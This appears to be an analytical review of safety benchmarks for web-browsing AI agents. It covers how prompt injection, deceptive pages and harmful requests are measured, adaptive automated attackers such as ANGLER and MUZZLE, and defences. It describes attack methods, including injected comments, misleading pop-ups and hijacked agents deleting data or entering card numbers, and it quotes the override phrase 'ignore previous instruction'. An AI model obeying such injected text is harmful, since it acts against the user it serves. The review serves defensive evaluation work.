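To check the outcome, WebTrap Park has the web page record which elements the agent clicks and exactly what it types. Many earlier benchmarks relied on agents' internal logs, which different harnesses record in different formats. An agent's written reasoning may also not match what it does. Recording on the page lets developers test an agent without modifying it. In their later harness study, Wu and colleagues note that it also makes it possible to test commercial agents whose internal workings are secret.

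An agent's score on WebTrap Park is 100% minus the attack success rate, averaged over the three sources of risk. The Browser Use harness with screenshots and Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 80%. Agent-E with Claude Sonnet 4 and Skyvern with OpenAI's o3 both scored about 70%, but Agent-E resisted more injections (59% versus 45%) and Skyvern resisted more deceptive pages (73% versus 52%).

The average gives malicious users the same weight as each of the other two risks. A person choosing an agent for personal use has little reason to care whether it would refuse their own harmful requests. Agent-E refused or failed to complete every harmful request, which raised its average without making it safer for an honest user.

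Neither benchmark replaces narrower ones. SecureWebArena has few tasks of each kind, so a specialised test can vary a single attack in more detail. Researchers continue to publish such tests. For example, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests attempts to persuade web agents to abandon their tasks.

The table compares the main benchmarks for web agents with WebDecept, which tests deceptive shops, and SAFESEARCH, which tests search agents.

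| Benchmark | Attacker | Environment | Attack types | Outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | User | Includes real websites | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Whether the agent pursues the request |
| SafeArena | User | Four test websites | Harmful requests | Refusal, failed attempt or completion |
| WASP | Outsider | Test websites | Injected instructions | Whether the agent starts and completes the attacker's goal |
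| WebDecept | Outsider | Test shop | Pop-ups, banners, changed links, carts and totals | Whether the agent acts unsafely after reaching the deception |
| SecureWebArena | User or outsider | Six test websites | Six types, including jailbreaks, pop-ups and injections | Reasoning, actions and final result |
| WebTrap Park | User or outsider | Isolated test websites | Harmful requests, injections and deceptive design | Clicks and typed text |
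| SAFESEARCH | Outsider | Real search results plus one unreliable site | Five risks, including misinformation and hidden advertising | Whether the final answer is unsafe |

Researchers don't always label these benchmarks consistently. SecureWebArena lists SafeArena in a comparison table as a test of threats from the environment, but its text correctly describes SafeArena as a test of harmful requests from users.

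### What benchmarks rarely test

Prompt injection receives the most research attention. It appears in 38 of the 98 sources that Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed, while attacks on an agent's goals or plans appear in four. These counts may not reflect what attackers do. Franklin and colleagues report that many of their trap categories have no standard benchmark.

Factual harm is harder to find in the literature, partly because security researchers traditionally classify attacks by whether they affect confidentiality (who can see the data), integrity (whether someone can alter data or behaviour without permission) or availability (whether the system keeps working). Wang and colleagues class 30 of their 37 papers under integrity, which covers both unauthorised payments and false answers. Their table lists misinformation as the attack's goal in only one paper, about a medical system.

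Factual harm is probably more common in these papers than the label "misinformation" suggests. Another seven describe attacks meant to change a score or ranking, for example by making an AI reviewer overrate a scientific paper. Anyone who relies on that review receives a false claim, though the researchers don't call it misinformation.

Some surveys define attacks in a way that excludes factual harm. Truong-Le and colleagues count an attack only if its effect goes beyond "an undesirable text response". An attack that made an agent falsely report that a hotel had closed would not count, even if the user then booked a worse one. This definition suits a study of what agents can do beyond producing text. But readers who use the survey's figures to judge which harms matter most would miss much of the harm that agents cause by misinforming people.

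Factual harm is also harder to check automatically. A sent message leaves a record in a database, but researchers need to know the truth to recognise a false answer. They also have to decide whether the agent endorsed the claim or only mentioned it. WebTrap Park's records of clicks and typing can't capture a false answer the agent gives in the chat.

Researchers can more easily test whether an answer changes. In one experiment cited by Franklin and colleagues, instructions injected into the code of 280 saved web pages altered 15–29% of summaries, depending on the model. But an altered summary may still be true. Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by inventing products or facts, as Luo and colleagues did.

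Tests of social harm are limited in a different way, because their environments contain no real people to harm. Researchers can count the advertisements that an agent sends to 20 invented contacts, but they can't measure how many real people would be annoyed, buy something or stop trusting the sender. Sending spam to real people to find out would be unethical.

As a result, researchers mostly test social harm by giving agents harmful requests and seeing whether they comply. SafeArena's harassment and misinformation tasks, for example, all come from the user. In WebTrap Park, Wu and colleagues sort malicious requests by aim, including misinformation and abusive behaviour, but they sort injections by technique, such as visible or invisible text in a form. They sort deceptive pages partly by aim, but those aims concern the user's permissions, downloads and data. The hotel's advertisement therefore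 has no obvious category that covers both the outside attacker and the harm to the contacts.

The available test websites may also limit what researchers test. SecureWebArena's six sites came from benchmarks that measured how well agents complete tasks, and none is an email or messaging service. Researchers would have to build such a service and fill it with contacts to run the hotel's attack as described.

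Researchers could also improve benchmarks without building new websites by keeping better records. A benchmark for factual harm could compare the agent's final answer with facts the researchers had put on the pages. One for social harm could record who received each message and whether the user knew them. Truong-Le and colleagues recommend that future studies report the "affected stakeholder" separately from the attacker's goal and the impact, although they did not code this for their own 284 attacks.

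## What an attack success rate measures

When an attack on a web agent fails, the reason is often unclear. Suppose hidden text on a hotel's page tells the agent to change the email address on the user's booking account, and the address stays the same. The agent may have ignored the instruction, or it may have tried to follow it but lacked the skill. An attack success rate counts both cases as failed attacks. But an agent that failed only because it lacked the skill could become dangerous once its developer improves its browsing.

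### Starting an attack and finishing it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) scored each attack twice to tell these cases apart. The attacker could write posts and comments on copies of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab, but could not change the rest of the page. The attacker had 21 goals, such as deleting the user's project, changing the user's email address or posting an abusive comment. The user's requests were simple, such as upvoting a post. Combining each goal with two user requests and two ways of writing the injection gave 84 tests per agent.

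GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent had started pursuing the attacker's goal. A program separately checked the website's final state to see whether the agent had achieved that goal. Depending on the model, harness and defence, agents started pursuing the goal in 16.7–85.7% of tests but achieved it in only 0–16.7%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rate on both measures, starting in 72 tests and finishing in 14.

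The researchers also labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand in one set of tests. In nearly half of those tests, its first action after reading the injection served the attacker. It sometimes went back to the user's request, but it often clicked on irrelevant things, even when its written reasoning still described the attacker's goal. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence".

An agent with an attack success rate of zero can still be easy to hijack. In one harness, GPT-4o-mini completed none of the attacks, but it started 53.6% of them and completed only 29.8% of the user's requests. In another, it completed 2.4% of the attacks, started 34.5% and completed 75.0% of the user's requests. Ranking the harnesses by completed attacks would favour the first, even though the agent was easier to hijack and less useful there.

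Attacks can also rank differently on the two measures. When the attacker put the instruction inside a link's address, o1 started carrying out 97.6% of the attacks and finished 9.5%. When the instruction was in ordinary text, it started 73.8% and finished 23.8%.

Some agents never reach the injection. Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) noticed this with GPT-4o in *RedTeamCUA*, which tested agents that operate a whole computer, including its browser. They therefore began each test on the page that contained the injection. Every agent still attempted more attacks than it completed, so the agents lacked other skills besides finding the page. The highest attempt rate was 92.5%, and the highest success rate was 66.2%.

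### Pairing each attack with a harmless task

WebTrap Farm, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues built for their harness study, tests the agent's skill separately. It pairs each of its 505 attacks with a harmless task that requires similar clicks and typing. If the attack is a request to post a biased statement on a forum, the paired task is to post a positive statement on the same forum. If the attack is a malicious page designed to trick the agent into downloading a file, the paired task is a direct request to download it.

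Each attack then receives one of three labels:

- **Attack success:** the agent carried out the unsafe action.
- **Defence success:** the agent did not carry out the unsafe action, but it completed the paired task.
- **Capability failure:** the agent did neither.

If S, D and C are the numbers of attacks with each label, in that order, the three measures are:

attack success rate = S / (S + D)

defence success rate = D / (S + D)

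task completion rate = (S + D) / (S + D + C)

In a hypothetical test, researchers run 100 attacks on an agent. The agent carries out 30, resists 40 and lacks the ability to carry out the other 30. The raw attack success rate is 30/100, or 30%. The corrected rate leaves out the capability failures, so it is 30/70, or 42.9%. The defence success rate is 40/70, or 57.1%, and the task completion rate is 70%.

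Both attack rates are useful. The raw rate measures how often this attacker succeeds against the current agent, which matters to someone using it today. The corrected rate measures how often the agent gives in when it has the skill to do what the attacker wants, but it doesn't predict how a more skilled version would behave. A more skilled version might resist all 30 of the attacks that the current agent lacks the skill to carry out, or none of them, so its raw rate across the 100 attacks could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

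A defence success also doesn't show that the agent recognised the attack. Wu and colleagues count a defence success even when the harness happened to leave out the injected text, or when the model overlooked it and carried on with the user's task. An agent that can click a download button when asked might also miss it by accident during the attack. To check how much chance mattered, the researchers ran the whole benchmark three times with two of the models. The rates had an average standard deviation of only 1.73 percentage points. This is good evidence that the totals are stable, though individual labels may still be wrong.

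### Results for models and harnesses

Wu and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL. Newer models exist, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so these rates don't describe the best agents now available.

The overall attack success rate for the open-source harnesses was 32.55%. The researchers also tested two commercial systems. The rate was 15.14% for Gemini Computer Use, running Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 16.85% for Claude Computer Use, running Claude Haiku 4.5. Both were weakest against deceptive design (25.51% for Gemini and 22.12% for Claude). Wu and colleagues credit the lower overall rates to stronger safeguards, but neither commercial model ran in the open-source harnesses, so the difference could also come from the models themselves.

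The researchers could test the same model in each of the open-source harnesses. GPT-4o's defence success rate ranged from 42.89% in Skyvern 2.0 to 83.79% in Agent-E. The best and worst harnesses were about 22 percentage points apart when averaged over all seven models, and the best and worst models were about 19 points apart when averaged over all six harnesses. By this rough measure, the choice of harness affected the defence success rate about as much as the choice of model.

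A regression analysis that accounted for task difficulty supports this. The harness, the model and their combination all had effects far too large to attribute to chance. The conclusion also held when the researchers relabelled the capability failures in extreme ways.

### Unsafe actions without attack text

Some pages in WebTrap Farm have an unsafe element, such as a credit-card field on a course-selection form, but no attack text. If attack text caused the unsafe actions, agents should take them much less often on these pages.

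Some agents took the unsafe action less often when the attack text or message was present. In the prompt-injection tests, SeeAct took it on 50.00% of the pages without attack text and 49.37% of the pages with it. In the deceptive-design tests, the text-based version of Browser Use took it on 41.27% of the pages without a message and 36.30% of those with one. Wu and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" sometimes alert a model because its safety training included similar phrases. A card field without such a phrase can look like an ordinary part of the form.

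An attack success rate of 49% can therefore include failures that the attacker's words didn't cause. To estimate the effect of those words, researchers have to subtract the rate on the same kind of page without them. For SeeAct, the difference is slightly below zero, so a filter that removed every injected instruction would have done little to help it. Agents took more unsafe actions without the attack text only in some cases, so this result doesn't show that such text is generally useless.

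### Whether a more capable agent is safer

A more capable agent might be safer because it understands more of what it reads and can recognise a trick. It might also be more dangerous because it can finish what an attacker asks it to do. These two effects influence different parts of the raw rate:

raw attack success rate = share of attacks started × share of started attacks completed

In *WASP*, o1 began carrying out 85.7% of the attacks and completed 19.4% of those, for an attack success rate of 16.7%. If a more skilled agent began just as many and completed 90% of them, its rate would be 77%. As agents get better at browsing, they complete more of the attacks they begin, so the success rate falls only if better judgement or stronger safeguards reduce the share they begin enough to outweigh this.

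Later results from Liao and colleagues suggest that agents' lack of skill no longer protects them much. When agents had to find their own way to the injection, Claude Opus 4.5 completed the attacker's goal in 83% of tests. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model they tested, did so in 50%, and they note that it had more advanced defences against injection. An agent can therefore become both more capable and safer, but the gain in safety may come from the added defences rather than its general ability.

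In the harness study, newer models resisted some attacks better but not others. The table shows the attack success rate for each model across the six harnesses.

| Model | Harmful user requests | Prompt injection | Deceptive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.15% | 35.86% | 46.57% |
| GPT-5.1 | 10.81% | 37.59% | 29.47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.52% | 36.48% | 33.97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.03% | 31.19% | 33.72% |
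| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.25% | 36.03% | 22.55% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 44.73% | 29.48% | 38.99% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.94% | 27.78% | 42.25% |

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models refused far more harmful requests than their predecessors and resisted more deceptive pages, but they were no better at resisting prompt injection. The two open Qwen models had the lowest attack success rates for prompt injection.

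Among harnesses, Skyvern 2.0 had the highest task completion rate, 85.25%, but a defence success rate of only 58.01%. Agent-E had the highest defence success rate, 79.76%, and a task completion rate of 61.33%. Wu and colleagues conclude that a more capable harness isn't necessarily a safer one. That conclusion is sound, but the two defence rates exaggerate how much more Agent-E demonstrably resisted. Multiplying them by the task completion rates gives approximate shares of all the attacks:

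| Harness | Resisted | Carried out the unsafe action | Capability failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 48.9% | 12.4% | 38.7% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 49.5% | 35.8% | 14.8% |

Agent-E and Skyvern resisted almost the same share of the attacks. Agent-E carried out far fewer, but it also had far more capability failures. If a more capable Agent-E would have resisted most of the attacks it was unable to carry out, it is the safer design. If it would have carried them all out, its rate of unsafe actions would have been about 51%, no better than Skyvern's. The paired tasks can identify these attacks, but they can't show how a more capable Agent-E would have responded to them.

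An agent's lack of skill can also cause harm. In one test, Skyvern 1.0 had to complete a job application that asked for a credit-card number at the end. It recognised the field as risky, left it empty and submitted the form. A more capable agent would have stopped there, but Skyvern failed to notice that the submission had succeeded and kept filling in the form again. Over these attempts, it went from describing the field as unsafe to describing it as irrelevant, then treated it as necessary and entered the card number.

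### How researchers check the outcome

Like WebTrap Park, WebTrap Farm checks most outcomes by recording what the agent clicks and types. These records don't cover what happens outside the page, so they can show that an agent clicked a malicious download button but not whether the file ran or damaged anything.

Checking the website's final state measures the harm more directly. In *WASP*, this check can confirm that the user's email address has changed or that private data has reached the attacker's server. To use it, researchers have to control the site and write a separate rule for each goal. The check also doesn't show partial progress, such as an agent completing four of five steps.

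*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) adds a graded score that measures how far the agent advances along a known sequence of malicious actions. Such a score can reveal a weakness before anyone fully exploits it. It is a poor measure of harm, though, because an agent can complete most of the steps without doing any damage, for example if it opens a project's settings but stops before clicking "Delete".

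*GreyZone* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its tests of complete applications. In one case, an automated attacker used an application's error messages to improve its request for a secret credential, but the application never revealed the credential. The paper recommends checking the outcome against explicit criteria and recording the steps that led to it.

Some outcomes require a judgement about meaning, such as whether a forum post is abusive. WebTrap Farm uses GPT-4o to judge these cases. Wu and colleagues compared its decisions with human judgements on 672 outputs and found 99.55% agreement, or about three disagreements, which could hardly change their results. Deciding whether an agent has started on an attack is harder, because a confused agent may look like a hijacked one. Evtimov and colleagues told their judge to count an agent as compromised only if it was actively pursuing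 the attacker's goal.

A less accurate judge can create a difference between two equally safe systems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show this with a formula. If α is the true attack success rate, then:

expected measured rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

The judge's true positive rate is the share of successful attacks that it labels as successes, and its false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes. In one example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

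In 100 attacks on one system, the judge recognises 38 of the 50 successes and wrongly counts 8 failures as successes, for a total of 46. In 100 attacks on the other, it recognises 45 of the 50 successes and wrongly counts 15 failures as successes, for a total of 60. The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, but it misses more successes on the first and wrongly counts more failures on the second. Researchers therefore need to report a judge's errors for each system they compare, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers rarely do.

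### Which comparisons are invalid

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Many comparisons between papers fail the first condition because the papers count different things.

| Test | What counts as a success | Which cases enter the calculation |
|---|---|---|
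| WASP, starting | A judge finds that the agent is pursuing the attacker's goal | All tests |
| WASP, completing | The website's final state meets the attacker's goal | All tests |
| WebTrap Farm | The agent takes the unsafe action | All attacks except capability failures |
| RedTeamCUA, main tests | The agent completes the attacker's goal | Tests that begin at the injection |
| WebDecept | The agent acts unsafely | Runs that reach the deception |

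Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 3.6% of the attacks in WASP and 42.9% in the main tests of RedTeamCUA. RedTeamCUA placed the agent directly at the injection, used different software, and included attacks with different goals, such as stealing or deleting files on the user's computer. The twelvefold difference therefore doesn't mean that the model became less safe or that either figure is wrong.

The success rates in WebTrap Farm and the AgentBait experiments by Wu and colleagues are also not comparable, although the two studies share several researchers. The average rate was 67.5% in AgentBait, while the rate for deceptive design in WebTrap Farm's open-source harnesses was 35.27%. AgentBait used only GPT-4o, whose rate for deceptive design in WebTrap Farm was 46.57%. Even the two GPT-4o rates come from different sets of harnesses and tasks, so the gap does not show that agents became more resistant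 between the studies.

A rate for one attempt can't be compared with a rate for the best of several. If an attack has probability p of succeeding and the attacker makes k independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 392, the chance of at least one success is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison of two ways to jailbreak a chat model. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but the first came from the best of 392 responses and the second from a single response. They also gave a similar model harmful prompts without any jailbreak, repeating each one 50 times at a setting that made the responses more random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts.

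The same problem affects the 73.0% rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OS-Blind, which counts a task if any of three runs caused harm. The average rate for a single run could be anywhere from 24.3%, if only one run of each counted task caused harm, to 73.0%, if all three did. The any-of-three rate is appropriate for an attacker who can try repeatedly and needs only one success, and the single-run rate for a user who makes a request once.

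*SIR* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the malicious command while still pursuing the user's task. If an agent abandoned the task and deleted the user's files, *SIR* would not count the attack, but RedTeamCUA, the benchmark from which *SIR* takes its cases, could. The stricter rule suits a study of attacks that users might not notice, but it gives a lower rate than counting all the damage would.

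Even when two rates measure the same thing, the difference between them may be due to chance. *SIR* uses 50 cases and reports 95% confidence intervals. If an attack succeeded in 25 of 50 cases, the interval would run from about 37% to 63%. If a second attack succeeded in 28, 50 cases would be too few to show that it was better.

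## Adaptive attackers and the testing of defences

Most of the attack success rates so far come from fixed attacks, which researchers wrote in advance and did not change during the test. Even if only 2 of 100 fixed attacks succeed, the agent may still be insecure, because attackers can learn from failed attempts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on how the agent or its defence responded to earlier attempts. For example, a hotelier whose planted review had no effect can reword it and try again.

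Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoDojo* that many defences for image-recognition systems withstood fixed attacks but broke when researchers adapted the attacks to them. Researchers in a later study broke 13 more defences, although the developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Defences for language models have a similar record. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) describe a study by Nasr and colleagues of 12 published defences. Attack success rates had been near zero in the original tests of most of these defences, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

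Repeated attempts also help an attacker. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, where adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The lower measured rates suggest that the agent resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried.

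### ANGLER and its near misses

*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains by learning. Its benchmark, REEF, has nine test websites based on services such as Facebook, Skyscanner and Slack. Each test combines an ordinary task with a malicious goal, such as sending an unauthorised message. The attack is either text added to the user's request or something on the page, such as a pop-up, an advert or injected text.

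Three programs, called verifiers, check the state of the website:

- **The user verifier** checks whether the agent completed the user's task.
- **The attacker verifier** checks whether the malicious change happened and was still in place at the end.
- **The recovery verifier** checks whether a malicious change that happened earlier had disappeared by the end.

The recovery verifier identifies near misses, such as when an attack leads an agent to change the email address on a booking account but the agent then changes it back. A test that checked only the final state would record the same result as if the agent had ignored the attack.

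ANGLER is an automated attacker that uses these near misses. It first tries a wide range of tasks and attack types. It then selects an earlier attempt, and a small language model rewrites the part that seems to have failed. For example, the model changes a pop-up's position or timing if the agent never saw it, and its wording or appearance if the agent saw it but didn't click. ANGLER estimates which of several rewritten attacks is most likely to succeed and runs that one.

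The researchers compared ANGLER with an attacker that chose valid attacks at random. Both had 100 attempts per website against each of eight models, on the same tasks, so extra attempts can't explain ANGLER's advantage. The table shows the averages and the results for some of the models. "Engagement" is how often the agent clicked the first element that ANGLER placed on a page.

| Model | Success of random attacks | Success of ANGLER | Engagement with ANGLER |
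|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4% | 41.2% | 74.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.1% | 17.2% | 69.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.0% | 15.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.9% | 9.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 11.6% | 14.6% | 41.1% |
| Average of all eight | 15.24% | 20.36% | 43.5% |

ANGLER's average success rate was higher than that of random attacks for all eight models and all nine websites, so the overall gain is probably real. The gains for individual models are less certain. Three runs of ANGLER against Qwen3-VL succeeded in 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0% of attempts. The comparison uses the highest of these rates, but the average of the three is only one percentage point above the rate for random attacks.

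The attacks also disrupted the users' own tasks. Agents completed 61.9% of these tasks without an attack, 46.4% under random attacks and 44.4% under ANGLER's attacks, so ANGLER's learning accounts for only about 2 points of the 17.5-percentage-point drop.

The two newest models in the table almost never clicked what ANGLER put on the page. Attacks that added text to the user's request still succeeded about a third of the time against both models, and probably account for most of ANGLER's successes against them. An outsider who can only post a review cannot directly add such text.

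### MUZZLE and OpenAI's automated attacker

ANGLER chooses from attacks that fit a predefined set of options. The automated attacker in *MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues, 2026) has more freedom. It monitors an agent doing an ordinary task, identifies the parts of the pages that the agent relies on, and writes an injection for one of them. If the attack fails, it analyses the record of the run and tries different wording or a different place.

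It found 44 attacks on four test websites. Comments and replies were usually the best places for an injection, partly because new posts on the busy forum soon disappeared from view. In one attack, an agent browsing classified adverts signed in to a separate database tool and deleted a table of orders.

In a direct comparison, MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20.0% for the fixed templates from *WASP*. The comparison favours MUZZLE because the researchers chose goals for which it had already found a working attack. The models tested were also fairly old, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

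MUZZLE's results for two harnesses suggest that they shouldn't be ranked by fixed attacks alone. Agent-E was the most resistant harness in the study by Wu and colleagues, but on MUZZLE's code-hosting site, with GPT-4o, it carried out the attacker's goal in 7 of 15 runs, compared with 3 of 15 for Browser Use. Agent-E's planner is told only whether each step succeeded, so it can't detect when the component operating the browser has done something else. Fifteen runs per harness are too few to establish a new ranking, but they give a plausible reason to think the old one might not hold.

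OpenAI gave the automated attacker it used to test Atlas more information than an outsider would have. Before settling on an attack, the attacker could send a draft to a simulator, which returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. It could then revise the draft and try again. OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, so that it would learn to direct the agent through long sequences of actions. Some of its attacks took tens or hundreds of steps.

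### Training

A developer can train a model on known attacks so that it learns to ignore similar ones, as OpenAI did with Atlas. This defence doesn't require an extra check while the agent is working, but the developer has to repeat the training as attackers find new methods.

Published training-based defences have not withstood strong adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that attackers with access to the model's internal parameters succeeded in 80–100% of cases against one such defence, StruQ, and in 46% or 88% against another, SecAlign, depending on the test. Outsiders don't have this access to most commercial models.

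The engagement rates in Huang and colleagues' study are more encouraging. In the same harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked the attacker's element in 69.1% of page-based attacks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 1.9%. The newer model's much greater resistance to ANGLER's pop-ups and adverts may be due to training against injections, but the study doesn't test the cause.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate model or program that examines the page and flags any attack it finds. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites WAInjectBench, a test of such detectors for web agents. Some of the detectors recognised explicit instructions and visible changes to images, but they largely failed when an attack contained no explicit instruction or the changes were imperceptible.

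Zhang and colleagues tested this weakness with their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI. They added pop-ups to screenshots of ten real websites, made to look like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again after a session expires. Each pop-up's button starts a download or opens the attacker's page, but its destination appears only in the page code. These pop-ups are closer to deceptive design than to prompt injection, since each gives the agent a false reason to click.

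The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and saw its responses. It had up to ten attempts to change a pop-up's wording and the appearance of the pages. The table shows how often each of two agents completed the attacker's goal, such as typing into a fake login form. One agent received screenshots with a list of page elements, and the other received only screenshots.

| Defence | Screenshots and elements, fixed | Screenshots and elements, adaptive | Screenshots only, fixed | Screenshots only, adaptive |
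|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | Not reported | 92.0% | Not reported |
| WARD-2B (detector) | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard (detector) | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Safety warning from *WASP* | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| Examples of cautious reasoning | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

The detector SnapGuard shows how a fixed test can mislead. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, which plain borders in the test pages often triggered. SnapGuard had not detected the deception, and an attacker who could change the pages' appearance usually got past it.

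Across all the defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against each agent. Adaptation accounts for only a small part of that rate, since by a tally of the published results, the fixed pop-ups already succeeded 81% of the time against one agent and 78% against the other. Both agents ran Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model against which the pop-ups usually succeeded when there was no defence, so the model itself added little protection beyond the detectors.

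*WARD* (2026) reports that its detector is robust to adaptive attacks, which seems to contradict these results. But one of its tests reused the method that had generated the detector's training attacks, and another used text injections against agents that answer questions or write code. Neither test shows that the detector would recognise a harmless-looking pop-up, and it missed most of the fixed pop-ups in AdaptiveVPI.

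Zhang and colleagues then retrained the WARD detector on their own attack pages. This reduced the success rate of those attacks to zero, but it raised the detector's false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot-only agent and to 76.7% for the other. If a hotel search involved five harmless pop-ups and each had an independent 38.9% chance of triggering an alarm, the agent would finish the search without an alarm only about 9% of the time.

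Ma and colleagues found similar problems with text filters. Their agents called functions, such as one for making a payment, rather than operating a browser. In each of six rounds, a language model wrote a new injection based on how often earlier ones had succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, this raised the attack success rate against the filter PIGuard from 0.0% to 28.0%. Even without an attack, PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, reduced the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half, because they also removed text that the agent needed.

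### Filtering the page and keeping to the user's goal

A harness can show the model only the parts of a page that seem relevant to the task. It can also repeatedly remind the model of the user's original request, so that the model checks instructions on the page against that request. Wu and colleagues tested these and other design choices by adding or removing one feature at a time. They used GPT-4o, with 100 attacks from malicious users and 100 from web pages.

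The table shows the share of attacks that the harness stopped at the stage the researchers changed. It leaves out capability failures and attacks that an earlier stage had already stopped.

| Feature | Harness | Source of attack | Stopped with the feature | Stopped without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed interpretation of the user's goal | Agent-E | User | 75.6% | 53.9% |
| Risk warnings in the planning prompt | Browser Use with screenshots | User | 73.9% | 43.5% |
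| Risk warnings in the planning prompt | Agent-E | User | 92.9% | 69.8% |
| Filtering of page elements | Agent-E | Web page | 56.9% | 50.7% |
| Reminder of the user's goal while planning | Skyvern 1.0 | Web page | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Original request shown to the planner | Agent-E | Web page | 43.6% | 19.4% |

Filtering had the smallest effect. With at most 100 attacks in each condition, a difference of six percentage points could easily be due to chance. Filtering could also hide a cancellation rule that the user cares about.

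Showing Agent-E's planner the user's original request had a larger effect. Normally one model summarises the task and the page for another, so an instruction from the page can reach the planner looking like part of a trusted plan. If the planner also sees the original request, it can check the plan against it. This takes little extra work because the harness already has the request.

These results support the design changes, but only against fixed attacks. They also don't show how much the overall attack success rate would change, because a later stage may stop an attack that gets past an earlier one.

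DeAction, one of the defences in AdaptiveVPI, applies the same principle to individual actions. It uses a second model to check whether each proposed action fits the user's task, much like the consistency check in the AgentBait experiments. It was best at blocking requests for permissions, which are rarely relevant to tasks such as finding a cheap television. But on harmless pages, it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs with the agent that received page elements and in 5 of 60 with the screenshot-only agent.

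Checks against the user's goal work less well when the goal is vague. Ma and colleagues compared precise requests, such as changing an address to one the user gives, with open-ended requests that leave the choice of action to the content, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases with precise requests and 54.2% with open-ended ones. A planted task on a to-do list looks like any other task. OpenAI advises users to give agents specific instructions, which reduces the risk but leaves users with more of the planning.

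### Separating instructions from data

Language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, but the software around them can. In the CaMeL system, the plan comes from the user's request, and text from outside can't add steps to it. The system labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before the agent acts, ordinary software rather than a language model checks these labels, so an attacker's instructions can't override the check.

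In the Lisbon booking, the user's request would produce a plan to search for hotels, compare prices and cancellation terms, and book one. A review could supply information for the comparison but could not add a step to open the user's email.

Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent using the CaMeL defence completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that call functions, while under attack. Without the defence, the agent completed 84%. No injection of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded, but the model had to process about 2.8 times as much text. In Ma and colleagues' adaptive tests, CaMeL remained the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models.

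This approach is hardest to use when outside text has to determine the action. For example, a user might ask an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to a calendar. Strict separation would stop the agent from acting on the email. CaMeL is also not designed to prevent misleading summaries.

### Limits on permissions

A harness can restrict which functions an agent calls and with what arguments, whatever the model decides. Progent does this with rules that software checks before each call. A language model writes the rules for each task and can update them as the agent works, which may let an attacker influence the rules.

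Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack that presented the malicious action as a necessary step the user had already approved, hoping the rule-writing model would allow it. They tested it on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it, while their adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6%. They suggest the gentler wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey, so the low rate could reflect a weak attack.

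The researchers work for a company building security tools of this kind, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. Their result is more convincing alongside that of Ma and colleagues, whose independent, more flexible attacker succeeded in only 7.7% of cases against Progent with GPT-4o-mini.

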